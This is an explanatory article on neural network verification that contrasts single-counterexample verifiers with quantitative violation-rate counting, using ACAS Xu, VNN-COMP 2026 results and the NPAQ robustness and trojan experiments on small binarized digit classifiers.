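# Quantitative and traditional verification of neural networks: counting counterexamples versus finding one

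## What does a traditional verifier prove, and what does its counterexample tell you?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A test runs the network on one input, whereas a verifier tries to prove that the network meets some requirement on every input in a set, which is usually infinite. Interest in verification comes mostly from safety-critical uses such as avionics, vehicle control and medical diagnosis, where a network can pass a large test set and still fail badly on an untested input.

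Most verifiers check whether any input in the set breaks the requirement, and if one does, they return it as a counterexample. Quantitative verification, a newer line of work, measures what share of the inputs break the requirement. It uses the same definitions and many of the same algorithms. The case for it is that a single counterexample doesn't show how common failures are.

### The verifier's question

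A trained network is a fixed function f that turns a list of n numbers (pixel values, sensor readings) into a list of m numbers (scores for classes or for actions). *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes f as a chain of simpler functions, called layers. Some layers only multiply by fixed weights and add constants. Others apply an activation function to each number, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most of the difficulty of verification comes from ReLU, because each neuron that applies it can be in either of two states, and the number of combinations doubles with each such neuron.

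A property requires the output to lie in an allowed set Y whenever the input lies in a stated region X. Local robustness is the standard example. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for an image classifier. For an image x₀ that the network labels i₀, X contains every image x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than ε. The property requires the score for i₀ to stay above every other score throughout X. It does not require i₀ to be the right label, so a network can be robust around an image that it misclassifies. Each proof covers only the region around one image.

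To check a property, the verifier looks for an exception. The property itself has the form

∀ x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

and the verifier asks whether

∃ x ∈ X: f(x) ∉ Y.

A traditional verifier answers SAT or UNSAT, terms from logic solvers whose meanings newcomers easily reverse. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that some input satisfies the description of a violation, so the property fails. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the property requires an output of at least 0. For the input (1, 0), the first layer gives (5, −1), ReLU turns this into (5, 0), and the last layer gives −5. The verifier therefore returns SAT, with (1, 0) as the counterexample.

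A verification run that produces neither a proof nor a counterexample ends in "unknown", because the verifier timed out, crashed or used a method too coarse to settle the case. This is common. For VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran a leading verifier on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. On the worst network, 14.33% did, even though all six networks came from a training method designed to produce provable robustness.

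Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. Completeness sets no time limit, so a complete verifier can still time out on every problem an engineer cares about. Lacking soundness is worse than lacking completeness, which only wastes time, because an unsound verifier can certify an unsafe network.

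Soundness is also harder to achieve than its definition suggests, because proofs usually treat f as a function on real numbers, while computers round. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x increases over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls slightly, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Such errors accumulate through the layers, and Manino and colleagues note that they are large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs.

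### Two ways to an answer

A constraint solver treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities. Weighted sums become linear equations, and the input region and the forbidden outputs become inequalities. Each ReLU adds two possible cases, since the neuron is either active and outputs its input, or inactive and outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, all the constraints are linear, and linear programming can handle them. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, so the solver fixes the states one at a time and abandons a branch as soon as its constraints contradict each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that one such tool, NeuralSAT, also records each impossible combination and skips every later branch that contains it. If every branch ends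 in a contradiction, the property holds, but if a branch has a solution, that solution is the counterexample.

Bound propagation starts from limits on the inputs and computes limits on each layer's numbers in turn, up to the outputs. If the output limits fall inside the allowed set, the property holds. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number but ignores how the numbers depend on each other, which can make the limits too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂. Since z = 2x₁, it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic places y₁ and y₂ each in [−2, 2] and therefore z in [−4, 4], twice the true width. A property requiring z ≥ −3 would hold, but these limits cannot prove it. Splitting the input region at x₂ = 0 and computing the limits again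 places z in [−3, 3] on each half, which is enough to prove the property.

Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. This kind of splitting makes it complete, and the combined method is called branch and bound. Ren and colleagues describe a variant that splits on a ReLU instead of on an input. One subproblem assumes that the neuron is active and the other that it is inactive, so the neuron is linear in both and the bounds tighten. The verifier splits again any subproblem it can't prove. Better bounds mean fewer splits, so the leading tools replace plain intervals with linear functions of the original input, which preserve the dependence that interval arithmetic loses (in the example above they give [−2, 2] exactly). A graphics processor can compute bounds for thousands of subproblems at once. Many tools first run a quick attack that follows the network's gradient towards a forbidden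 output, because finding a counterexample this way makes the rest of the work unnecessary.

### ACAS Xu and the property φ2

The most familiar test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists the inputs as the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading and speed, and the speed of one's own aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network applies. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (stay on course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

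These networks come with ten safety properties. The second, φ2, covers situations where an intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest of the five scores. The network issues the advisory with the lowest score, so a violation means that it ranks staying on course as the worst option when there is little danger, and therefore advises a turn. The property is quite weak, because a network can satisfy it and still advise needless turns, as long as it ranks some other advisory last.

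Tools nevertheless found counterexamples to φ2 on 39 of the 45 networks in the 2026 competition and proved the property on the other six. This count assumes that the competition's instance-by-instance results are ordered by property, which the totals support. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), which aims to repair φ2 on every network that violates it, reports 34 cases. Excluding the first nine networks on the competition's list also leaves 34 violations, so the lower figure probably comes from a smaller set of networks.

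### What verifiers can handle in 2026

ACAS Xu is no longer hard to verify. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, took about half a second or less to find each counterexample to φ2 and between 2 and 13 seconds to complete each of the six proofs. Much of this success depends on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, settled only 92 of the 186.

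The competition has run annually since 2020, and α,β-CROWN has won it every year since 2021. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results list thirteen tools. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. That figure somewhat overstates what the best verifiers can do, since participants propose the benchmarks and vote on them, and nearly a third of the instances come from one set of very small text classifiers.

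The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel vary, though others let all 150,528 numbers in the image change. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, the same tool settled 123 of 200 instances. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks do, which makes their bounds looser. The benchmark's designers had also removed the cases that a simple method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, but that score deserves some suspicion, because the designers had also filtered out nearly every case with a known counterexample and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

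Manino and colleagues say the best verifiers can handle robustness properties for networks of over a million neurons, and describe anything beyond a few million as a challenge. Memory is one limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. Large language models are well beyond the size these verifiers can handle. In the competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier of about 4,000 parameters that sorts those lists, not the language model.

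### The uses and limits of one counterexample

A counterexample refutes the claim that the property holds, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. When two tools disagree, the competition therefore requires the one reporting a violation to produce its input, which the organisers replay in a fixed software environment. The input must lie inside the region, with no tolerance. If the output breaks the property only within a rounding tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points but the result does not count against a rival's proof. An UNSAT verdict is harder to check, because the competition does not yet require tools to submit machine-checkable proofs. Ladner and colleagues list that as a long-term goal. Tools do give wrong or unsupported verdicts. In the main track, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties and nnenum received 58. Even α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with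 deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Engineers can also use a counterexample to repair the network. They retrain it to behave correctly on the failing input, run the verifier again and repeat with any new counterexample. The 2023 repair study did this for φ2. The original training data for ACAS Xu were unavailable, so the researchers sampled inputs at random and used the original network's scores to keep the repaired version close to it elsewhere. Each round removes the known failure and perhaps its neighbours. If the verifier returns SAT again, the engineer does not learn whether the retraining eliminated almost all of the violations or hardly any.

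An UNSAT result proves that no input in the region violates the property, but a SAT result shows only that at least one does, and possibly all of them. Marzari and colleagues point out that SAT leaves open how many violating inputs exist, how likely the system is to meet one in operation, and which of two failing networks is safer. The last question matters in practice for φ2 because 39 networks get the same SAT verdict. One of them might order an unnecessary turn only at a few unusual combinations of speed and angle, while another might do so across much of the region.

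A single counterexample says little about how common violations are, because it is not a random draw from them. An attack returns the first violation its search reaches, and a constraint solver returns the solution of whichever branch it happened to explore. Whether the counterexample looks strange or ordinary is therefore only weak evidence of whether violations are rare or common. On small networks, some verifiers can provide more than one counterexample. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of violating inputs when its exact analysis finishes, and a yes-or-no answer does not include the size of that set.

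## What does it mean to say that a model breaks a property on 3% of its inputs?

The violation rate measures how much of the input region breaks the property. For a finite region, Marzari and colleagues define it as a ratio of two counts:

violation rate = (inputs in the region that break the property) / (all inputs in the region)

They calculate the violation rate for their small two-input network, which has the counterexample (1, 0). If each input can be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the region contains 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The network breaks the property at 8,951 of them, so the rate is 87.7%. A network that failed only at (1, 0) would have a rate of about 0.01%.

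The rate also distinguishes ACAS Xu networks that all receive the verdict SAT on φ2. Boetius and colleagues list exact rates of 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20% for three of them, weighting every input in the region equally. The worst of the three breaks the property on about fifteen times as much of the region as the best.

A region of real numbers has infinitely many points, so a probability has to replace the ratio of counts. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a function s(x) that is 0 or more when the input x breaks the property and negative otherwise. They combine it with an input distribution p(x), which gives weights to the inputs in the region, and integrate:

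violation rate = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx

The term 1[s(x) ≥ 0] equals 1 for inputs that break the property and 0 for all others, so the integral adds up the weight of the violations. This total is the chance that an input drawn at random from p breaks the property. If all inputs have equal weight, the chance is the volume of the violating part of the region divided by the volume of the whole region. A figure of 3% has no definite meaning unless the region and distribution are stated.

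Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, call estimating such numbers quantitative verification. Marta Kwiatkowska and other computer scientists had already used that name for analyzing models of probabilistic systems, such as a communication protocol that loses each message with a known probability. Those systems behave randomly, whereas a trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, and the randomness is in which input it receives.

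### A three-bit example

The 2019 paper by Baluta and colleagues gives an example of a network f that takes three bits and outputs one, so it has eight possible inputs. An attacker wants to plant a trojan in f, altering it so that any input with a certain trigger produces the output the attacker wants. Here the trigger is a 1 in the third bit and the attacker wants the output 0. The owner wants the opposite, so the property is "if the third bit is 1, output 1".

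The attacker makes two attempts. One sets nine weights to zero and produces the network f1. The other sets a single weight to zero and produces f2. Four inputs have a 1 in the third position, and these form the input region:

| Input | Output of f | Output of f1 | Output of f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0 (violation) | 0 (violation) | 0 (violation) |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 (violation) |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
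| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Violation rate | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

A yes-or-no verifier returns SAT for all three networks and could return 001 as the counterexample each time. The counts show that changing nine weights did not increase the attacker's number of successes, while changing one weight doubled it. The counts do not identify which inputs fail. A network that failed only on 111 would also have a 25% failure rate but behave differently from f.

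The percentages depend on the denominator. Baluta and colleagues divide by all 2³ = 8 possible inputs, which gives 12.5% for f and 25% for f2. That is the chance that a random three-bit input both carries the trigger and produces a 0. Dividing by the four inputs in the region gives the chance of a 0 among inputs that carry the trigger, which is 25% for f and 50% for f2. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who compares the 25% for f from the second with the 25% for f2 from the first would wrongly conclude that f and f2 are equally bad.

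### What a proof or a counterexample implies about the rate

A proof that the property holds throughout the region means the violation rate is 0 under every input distribution on that region. A counterexample in a finite region shows only that at least one input violates the property, so the minimum rate it implies depends on the size of the region. If all inputs are weighted equally, one counterexample among four inputs means a rate of at least 25%. In the trojan experiments on small black-and-white images in the same 2019 paper, there are 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, so one counterexample means a rate of at least about 10⁻²⁹.

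If a region is finite and every input in it has some weight, a violation rate of exactly 0 also means that the property holds. On a continuous region, the rate can be 0 even when the property fails. For example, a network with one input x between 0 and 1 might compute ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), which is the distance from x to 0.5. If the property requires an output above 0, the network breaks it only at x = 0.5. A single point has no length, so the violation rate under equal weights is 0, but a yes-or-no verifier would correctly return SAT.

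The example shows that Webb and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that an integral of exactly zero corresponds to the classical notion of a formally verifiable network. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) are more careful about this difference in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They train image classifiers to withstand all but a share ρ of the small changes that someone could make to an image. Setting ρ to 0 gives the essential supremum of the error, which is the lowest limit that the error stays under except on a set of probability zero. The true worst case can be higher.

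If a property allows ties, where the output lies exactly on the limit, then a violation rate of exactly 0 does prove that the property holds for a ReLU network on a box-shaped region. This requires the distribution to give some weight to every part of the region with positive volume. ReLU networks are continuous, so if the output misses the requirement by some margin at one point of the region, it also misses it throughout a small neighbourhood of that point, which has positive volume. Violations with zero volume can therefore arise only from ties. The example would have no violation if its property allowed an output of 0.

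Ties also affect what algorithms can guarantee. The method of Boetius and colleagues is complete only if inputs exactly on the limit have probability zero. They regard this as a mild restriction, because tightening the requirement by a tiny amount is enough to meet this condition. A reported 0 may also not be exact. The algorithm of Webb and colleagues stops and returns 0 once its estimate falls below a threshold, chosen in advance, that marks probabilities too small to matter for the purpose at hand.

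### The weights on the inputs

The rates in the three-bit example weight the four inputs equally. If 001 made up 90% of the triggered inputs the network received in use, f would break the property 90% of the time, not 25%. The network f2 fails wherever f fails and on one more input, so its rate is never lower than f's, whatever the weights. Most pairs of networks are not nested in this way. A network that failed only on 101 and 111 would fail more often than f under equal weights, but with 90% of the weight on 001 it would fail at most 10% of the time and be a much better choice than f.

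Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe action. That is right only if inputs are equally likely to come from every part of the region, and there is no reason to expect aircraft to meet at uniformly random distances, angles and speeds. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that their counts assume equal weights and leave weighted counting to future work. For data about people, equal weighting also counts implausible combinations of characteristics. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead use the distribution of real inputs, which they assume is non-adversarial, and require the network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε under that distribution.

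Whether a program satisfies a property can depend on the chosen input distribution. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) tests programs that predict whether a person has a high income, as if an employer were using them to set salaries. Its fairness condition requires the share of women who receive the "high" prediction to be more than 0.85 times the share of men who do. A small decision tree with four conditions passed when the researchers treated all personal characteristics as independent of each other. It failed under two Bayesian networks, probability models that include correlations between characteristics. The tree does not use a person's sex, so if sex is independent of the characteristics it does use, women and men receive the "high" prediction at the same rate and the tree passes. When sex is correlated with those characteristics, the rates can differ.

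*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) repeats the test with a sampling tool, VeriFair, on all 13 programs and all three distributions. Every program was fair under independent characteristics, but seven, all decision trees or linear classifiers, were unfair under both Bayesian networks. The verdict on the three neural networks was the same under all three distributions, but they had at most two hidden neurons, so this is little evidence about larger neural networks.

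Engineers rarely know the true distribution exactly, but they can roughly limit the resulting error. If no part of the region is more than c times as likely in use as the assumed distribution makes it, the true rate is at most c times the computed one. A rate of 3% under equal weights could be as high as 30% in use if some parts of the region are ten times as likely as assumed. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a more refined method, which starts from lower and upper limits on the input probabilities and on how the inputs depend on each other. It carries these limits through the network to get sound bounds on the probability that a linear property holds. The paper leaves the implementation to future work.

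Webb and colleagues point out that the weights could reflect how much damage a violation would do instead of how often an input occurs. A rate of 3% would then not mean that 3 in 100 inputs fail.

### The grid

Counting inputs such as distances and speeds requires choosing a grid, because they vary continuously, whereas binary inputs are already finite in number. The network that computes the distance from x to 0.5 shows how much the choice can matter. On a grid with steps of 0.01, it breaks its property at 1 of 101 points, or about 1%. With steps of 0.001, the rate falls to about 0.1%. With steps of 0.04, the grid misses 0.5, so no counterexample remains and the yes-or-no verdict changes along with the count. The rate depends less on the grid when the violations fill a solid part of the region. As an evenly spaced grid becomes finer, their share of the points approaches their share of the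 volume, as long as their boundary has no volume.

Marzari and colleagues assume a grid as fine as the machine's decimal digits allow and say that this is no limitation in practice. That is reasonable if the grid is evenly spaced, but the numbers computers use are not. In a single-precision number, 23 of the 32 bits determine its position between two neighbouring powers of two, so there are 2²³ such numbers from 1/2 up to 1, another 2²³ from 1/4 up to 1/2, and so on, with each interval half as wide as the one before. This continues for 126 intervals, down to 2⁻¹²⁶, and one last group of 2²³ numbers covers everything from there to zero. Of these 127 groups, 64 lie below 2⁻⁶³, so roughly half of all single-precision numbers between 0 and 1 are smaller than about 10⁻¹⁹.

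Counting machine numbers can give a very different violation rate from measuring volume. If a network with one input between 0 and 1 breaks its property whenever the input is 1/2 or more, its violation rate is 50% by volume but only 0.8% by machine numbers (1 in 127). A network that fails only on inputs below 2⁻⁶³ has a rate of about 50% by machine numbers and about 10⁻¹⁹ by volume. Both rates are correct, but only the rate by volume predicts how often the network will fail when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

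### Guarantees on the reported number

Even when the region, the weights and the grid are fixed, tools rarely compute the exact rate. They report a range or an estimate, and what a reader can conclude from it depends on the guarantee that comes with it.

Lower and upper bounds that are certain to have the true rate between them are the strongest guarantee short of an exact answer. For the ACAS Xu network with an exact rate of 1.43%, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues gives bounds of 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. A user can stop it earlier and still have correct, though wider, bounds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute the same kind of range for the probability that the output is safe, which is one minus the violation rate. The bounds from Boetius and colleagues are not quite certain,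 because their algorithm does not account for rounding errors when it adds up probabilities.

Tools that rely on random sampling give probably sound results instead. For the same ACAS Xu network, the tool ε-ProVe gives an upper bound of 3.61% on the violation rate, with 99.9% confidence. The bound is correct, but it is two and a half times the actual rate, so it would be wrong to say that the network fails on 3.61% of inputs. The violation rate is a probability over the choice of input, while the confidence is a probability over the tool's own random draws, as *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* states in its definition of a probabilistically sound verifier.

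An estimate with a relative-error guarantee is correct to within a factor. If N is the true count and r the reported one, the definition of Baluta and colleagues requires

Pr[ N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N ] ≥ 1 − δ

Their tool, NPAQ, uses ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 by default. For a true count of 1,000, it reports a number between 556 and 1,800 with probability at least 80%. This guarantee is loose for comparing networks, because true counts of 1,000 and 2,000 could be reported in the wrong order without violating it. Two reported counts have to differ by a factor of more than 1.8² = 3.24 before their ranges stop overlapping. The actual errors may be much smaller, since the results changed by less than 10% on three counts that the researchers repeated with ε = 0.1.

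Relative error is most useful for rare violations. If the true count is 0, the permitted range contains only 0, and if the true count is 1 or more, the range excludes 0. An estimate within the range therefore also shows whether a counterexample exists.

An additive-error guarantee does not have this advantage. It places the estimate within a fixed distance η of the true rate, again with probability at least 1 − δ. If η is one percentage point, an estimate of 3% means the true rate is between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But an estimate of 0 means only that the rate is at most 1%, so a region of 2⁹⁶ inputs could still contain up to about 8 × 10²⁶ counterexamples.

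Sometimes the user only needs to know whether the rate is below some limit θ. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, treats this as a variant of the counting problem, and Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool for it called PROVERO. If the rate is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, it returns "no" with at least that probability. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable. With θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%, a "yes" is therefore evidence that the rate is at most 10.1%, not 10%. The test cannot rank two networks that both pass, but it suits a manufacturer that has already decided how much risk is acceptable, which Webb and colleagues believe is the case in most practical applications.

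## What does the violation rate show about robustness that one adversarial example does not?

An adversarial example is a counterexample to local robustness, meaning an input close to the original that the network labels differently. We learn little about a particular network by finding one, because most networks have some. Baluta argues that because training is partly random, we should expect such inputs, and that it is more useful to ask whether there are enough of them to matter. The violation rate measures how common they are. It can also be used to compare two networks that both fail, or one network before and after a repair.

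In 2019, Baluta and colleagues published the first large test of the idea. Their tool, NPAQ, turns a network and a property into a logical formula and estimates how many inputs satisfy that formula. It works on binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs each take one of two values. They gave it 1,056 counting problems on 84 such networks, and it finished 97.1% of them within 24 hours each.

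### Four digit classifiers

The robustness experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each image reduced to 10 × 10 pixels that are either black or white. The researchers trained one network for each of four designs and picked 30 test images at random. For each network and image, NPAQ estimated how many of the images that differ from it by a few flipped pixels the network misclassifies. These are the average violation rates:

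| Design (neurons in each hidden layer) | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100) | 76% | 11.10% | 16.47% | 17.48% | 22.27% |
| 2 (50, 20) | 79% | 15.63% | 21.74% | 23.69% | 27.91% |
| 3 (100, 50) | 80% | 10.25% | 14.85% | 16.28% | 24.04% |
| 4 (200, 100, 100) | 88% | 13.15% | 16.03% | 21.17% | 38.70% |

A yes-or-no verifier would show almost none of this variation. The paper's test suite contains 960 robustness problems, half on these four networks and half on retrained versions. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), who later used the same suite to test faster tools, report that only 125 of the 960 have no violation. A yes-or-no verifier would return SAT for the other 835 (87%), whether the network fails on a handful of the nearby images or on most of them.

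An average violation rate of 11% could mean a rate of 11% around every image, or close to 100% around three images and almost zero around the other 27. The large number of SAT verdicts suggests that most images have at least some violations nearby, but the paper does not report how evenly the violations are spread across images.

The results are only weak evidence that greater accuracy reduces robustness. Design 4 has the highest accuracy and the highest violation rate at five flips, but NPAQ timed out on 17 of its 30 images at that distance, so its 38.70% rate presumably averages the other 13. If the rate around the missing 17 images averaged less than about 20%, Design 4 would do no worse than Design 2. With no assumption about those images, the average over all 30 could be anywhere from 17% to 73%. At four flips or fewer, where timeouts were rare, Design 2 had the highest rate.

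The most robust design also depends on the number of flips. Baluta and colleagues write that Design 1 has the fewest adversarial inputs for up to five flips, yet Design 3 has lower rates in the first three columns of the table. Both statements are correct if "up to five" means adding the columns. There are 75,287,520 ways to flip exactly five of 100 pixels but only about 4.1 million ways to flip four or fewer, so five-flip images make up 95% of the total and largely determine the combined rate. An engineer who expects one or two faulty pixels should prefer Design 3, but a combined rate for up to five flips would favor Design 1.

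### Whether the differences are real

Within two flips, Design 1 averages 561 violations and Design 2 averages 789, a ratio of 1.41. The guarantee alone does not establish that Design 2 is worse, because NPAQ guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, and two counts must therefore differ by a factor of 3.24 (1.8 squared) to be separated. No two designs in the table differ by that much at the same number of flips. The guarantee also allows one count in five, or about six of the 30 images, to fall outside its range.

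The actual errors were probably much smaller. When the researchers repeated three counts with a tighter tolerance, which took about 16 times as long, the results changed by only 3%, 5% and 9%. If the digit counts are that accurate, a ratio of 1.41 reflects a real difference. But the researchers repeated only three counts, all for networks that predict income, not digits.

A result from another tool, *QuantifyML*, gives reason for some caution about approximate counts. Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2021) used it to count how many images near a given digit a decision tree labels correctly when every pixel can become one shade lighter or darker. For an image of a 4, the count gives 99.99%, but the tree correctly labelled only 63.58% of 10,000 images sampled from the same region. If the sample was random, chance cannot explain this gap. An approximate count guaranteed to be within a factor of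 1.8 of the true count could be off by that much, because the two figures differ by a factor of 1.57.

A simpler way to check the small digit networks is to run them on every flipped image. Only 5,051 images lie within two flips of a given image, counting the image itself, so a computer can find the exact number of violations almost instantly. Even at five flips, a modern processor could probably run a network of this size on 75 million images in minutes, so Baluta and colleagues were hardly right to describe the space as too large to check one by one. Exact counts would also have settled the 17 missing cases for Design 4.

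### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples and train the network to label them correctly. Earlier work had suggested that binarized networks might be more robust without it. To test this, Baluta and colleagues retrained their four networks in two ways, both of which used the network's gradient to choose up to two pixels to flip in each training image. One method generated all the adversarial examples in advance and added them to the training set. The other generated new ones during training and replaced half of each batch with them. They saved every network after one and five passes through the data, which gave 16 hardened networks.

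Of these 16, 11 had more adversarial inputs within two flips than the plain network of the same design. In all four versions of Design 1, violations rose from 561 to between 615 and 960. The largest proportional increase was in Design 3, where generating examples during training raised the count from 518 to 961 after one pass. Generating the examples in advance lowered the count to 431 after five passes, the best result of all.

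Neither test accuracy nor a single counterexample would have revealed the problem. Design 1's test accuracy rose from 76% to between 82% and 84% with hardening, so accuracy alone would have suggested an improvement, and a search for one adversarial example would usually have succeeded both before and after hardening.

None of the 16 changes is large enough to be certain under NPAQ's guarantee. But if each count is accurate to within a factor of 1.1, nine of the 11 increases are too large for counting errors to explain, while none of the five decreases is. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that hardening made some of these networks worse, and poor evidence that it made any better. It does not show that the networks became easier to attack, because the violation rate counts all flips equally, including those an attacker would never choose.

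Baluta and colleagues suggest using the counts together with accuracy to select a network. Their example is a hardened version of Design 4 with 549 violations and an accuracy of 88.85%, the highest of the 16. The version of Design 3 with 431 violations has an accuracy of 85.23%. The counts do not determine which of the two is preferable, but they show how much less robust the more accurate network is.

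### Trojans and images of noise

The trojan experiment used a much larger input region. The attacker's trigger fixed four of the 100 pixels, and the region contained all 2⁹⁶ images that can be made by varying the other 96. The violation rate is the share of these images that receive the attacker's label. Researchers usually measure a trojan's success by adding the trigger to ordinary test images and counting how many receive that label.

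Baluta and colleagues compared the two measures for four designs and five target digits, saving each network after 1, 10 and 30 passes through the training data. The same snapshot was the most successful trojan by both measures in only 10 of the 20 cases. Choosing at random among the three snapshots would produce agreement in about seven. For design 1 with the target digit 9, the share of test images with the trigger that received the label 9 rose from 61.85% after 10 passes to 77.70% after 30, while the share of the whole region that did so fell from 12.11% to 0.19%. That fall is far too large for the tolerance of the counts to explain.

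NPAQ finished counting for 55 of the 60 snapshots, and only one of those 55 assigned the attacker's label to more than half of the region. Baluta and colleagues conclude that such an attack will fail on most inputs that carry the trigger but lie outside the test distribution.

Whether that matters depends on what the network receives in use. Nearly all of the 2⁹⁶ images look like random noise, and only a tiny share are recognisable as digits. An attacker would normally add the trigger to a picture of a digit, so 77.70% is the better figure for estimating the danger, and 0.19% would badly understate it.

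The rate over the whole region is more useful for finding out whether the network responds to the trigger by itself or only to the trigger on top of a digit. Even then, it has to be compared with how often the network gives the same label to static without the trigger, which the paper does not report. The highest rate in the experiment, 70.31%, was for a version of Design 1 with the target digit 1. If that network labels most static as a 1 even without the trigger, the trigger may have had little effect on the rate.

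This problem is much smaller in the robustness experiment, because an image with two flipped pixels still resembles the original digit. But flipping pixels at random adds specks, whereas real handwriting varies in slant and thickness. With five of 100 pixels flipped, some images may be ambiguous to people too, which would make it unclear whether a changed label is a mistake.

Noise is not an issue when every input in the region is meaningful. Usman and colleagues trained models to recognise properties of graphs with four nodes. There are 65,536 such graphs, all legitimate inputs, and the definition of each property determines the correct answer for every graph. On the task of recognising strict orders (relations that behave like "is smaller than"), a decision tree and a neural network had identical test scores, including an accuracy of 95.45%. Over all possible graphs, the tree was wrong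 on 2.79% and the neural network on 5.91%, a roughly twofold difference that did not appear in the test scores.

### Choosing between models

In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compare two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. Both networks are quantized, which means they store each number in a few bits, in this case eight. For one patient, the researchers let two of the measurements each take any of 33 values, which gives 1,089 inputs. Both networks misclassify some of these inputs, so a yes-or-no verifier returns SAT for both, but network A misclassifies 12 and network B misclassifies 273.

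Network B does better than A over 11 such regions, with an average violation rate of 4.6% against A's 9.6%, although A looks far better in the first comparison. A's worst rate is 57.3% and B's is 25.1%. B's worst rate matches the region with 273 violations, so the first comparison apparently showed B in its worst region. Like a proof of local robustness, a violation rate applies only to its own region, so choosing between these networks requires counts for many patients.

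The distance to the nearest adversarial example can rank networks' robustness in the opposite order from the violation rate. Baluta illustrates this with two classifiers. The first has its nearest adversarial example further from the original input than the second does, but it misclassifies most of the surrounding region, while the second gets most of it right. The second is the better choice for smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common label, because it labels most of the copies correctly.

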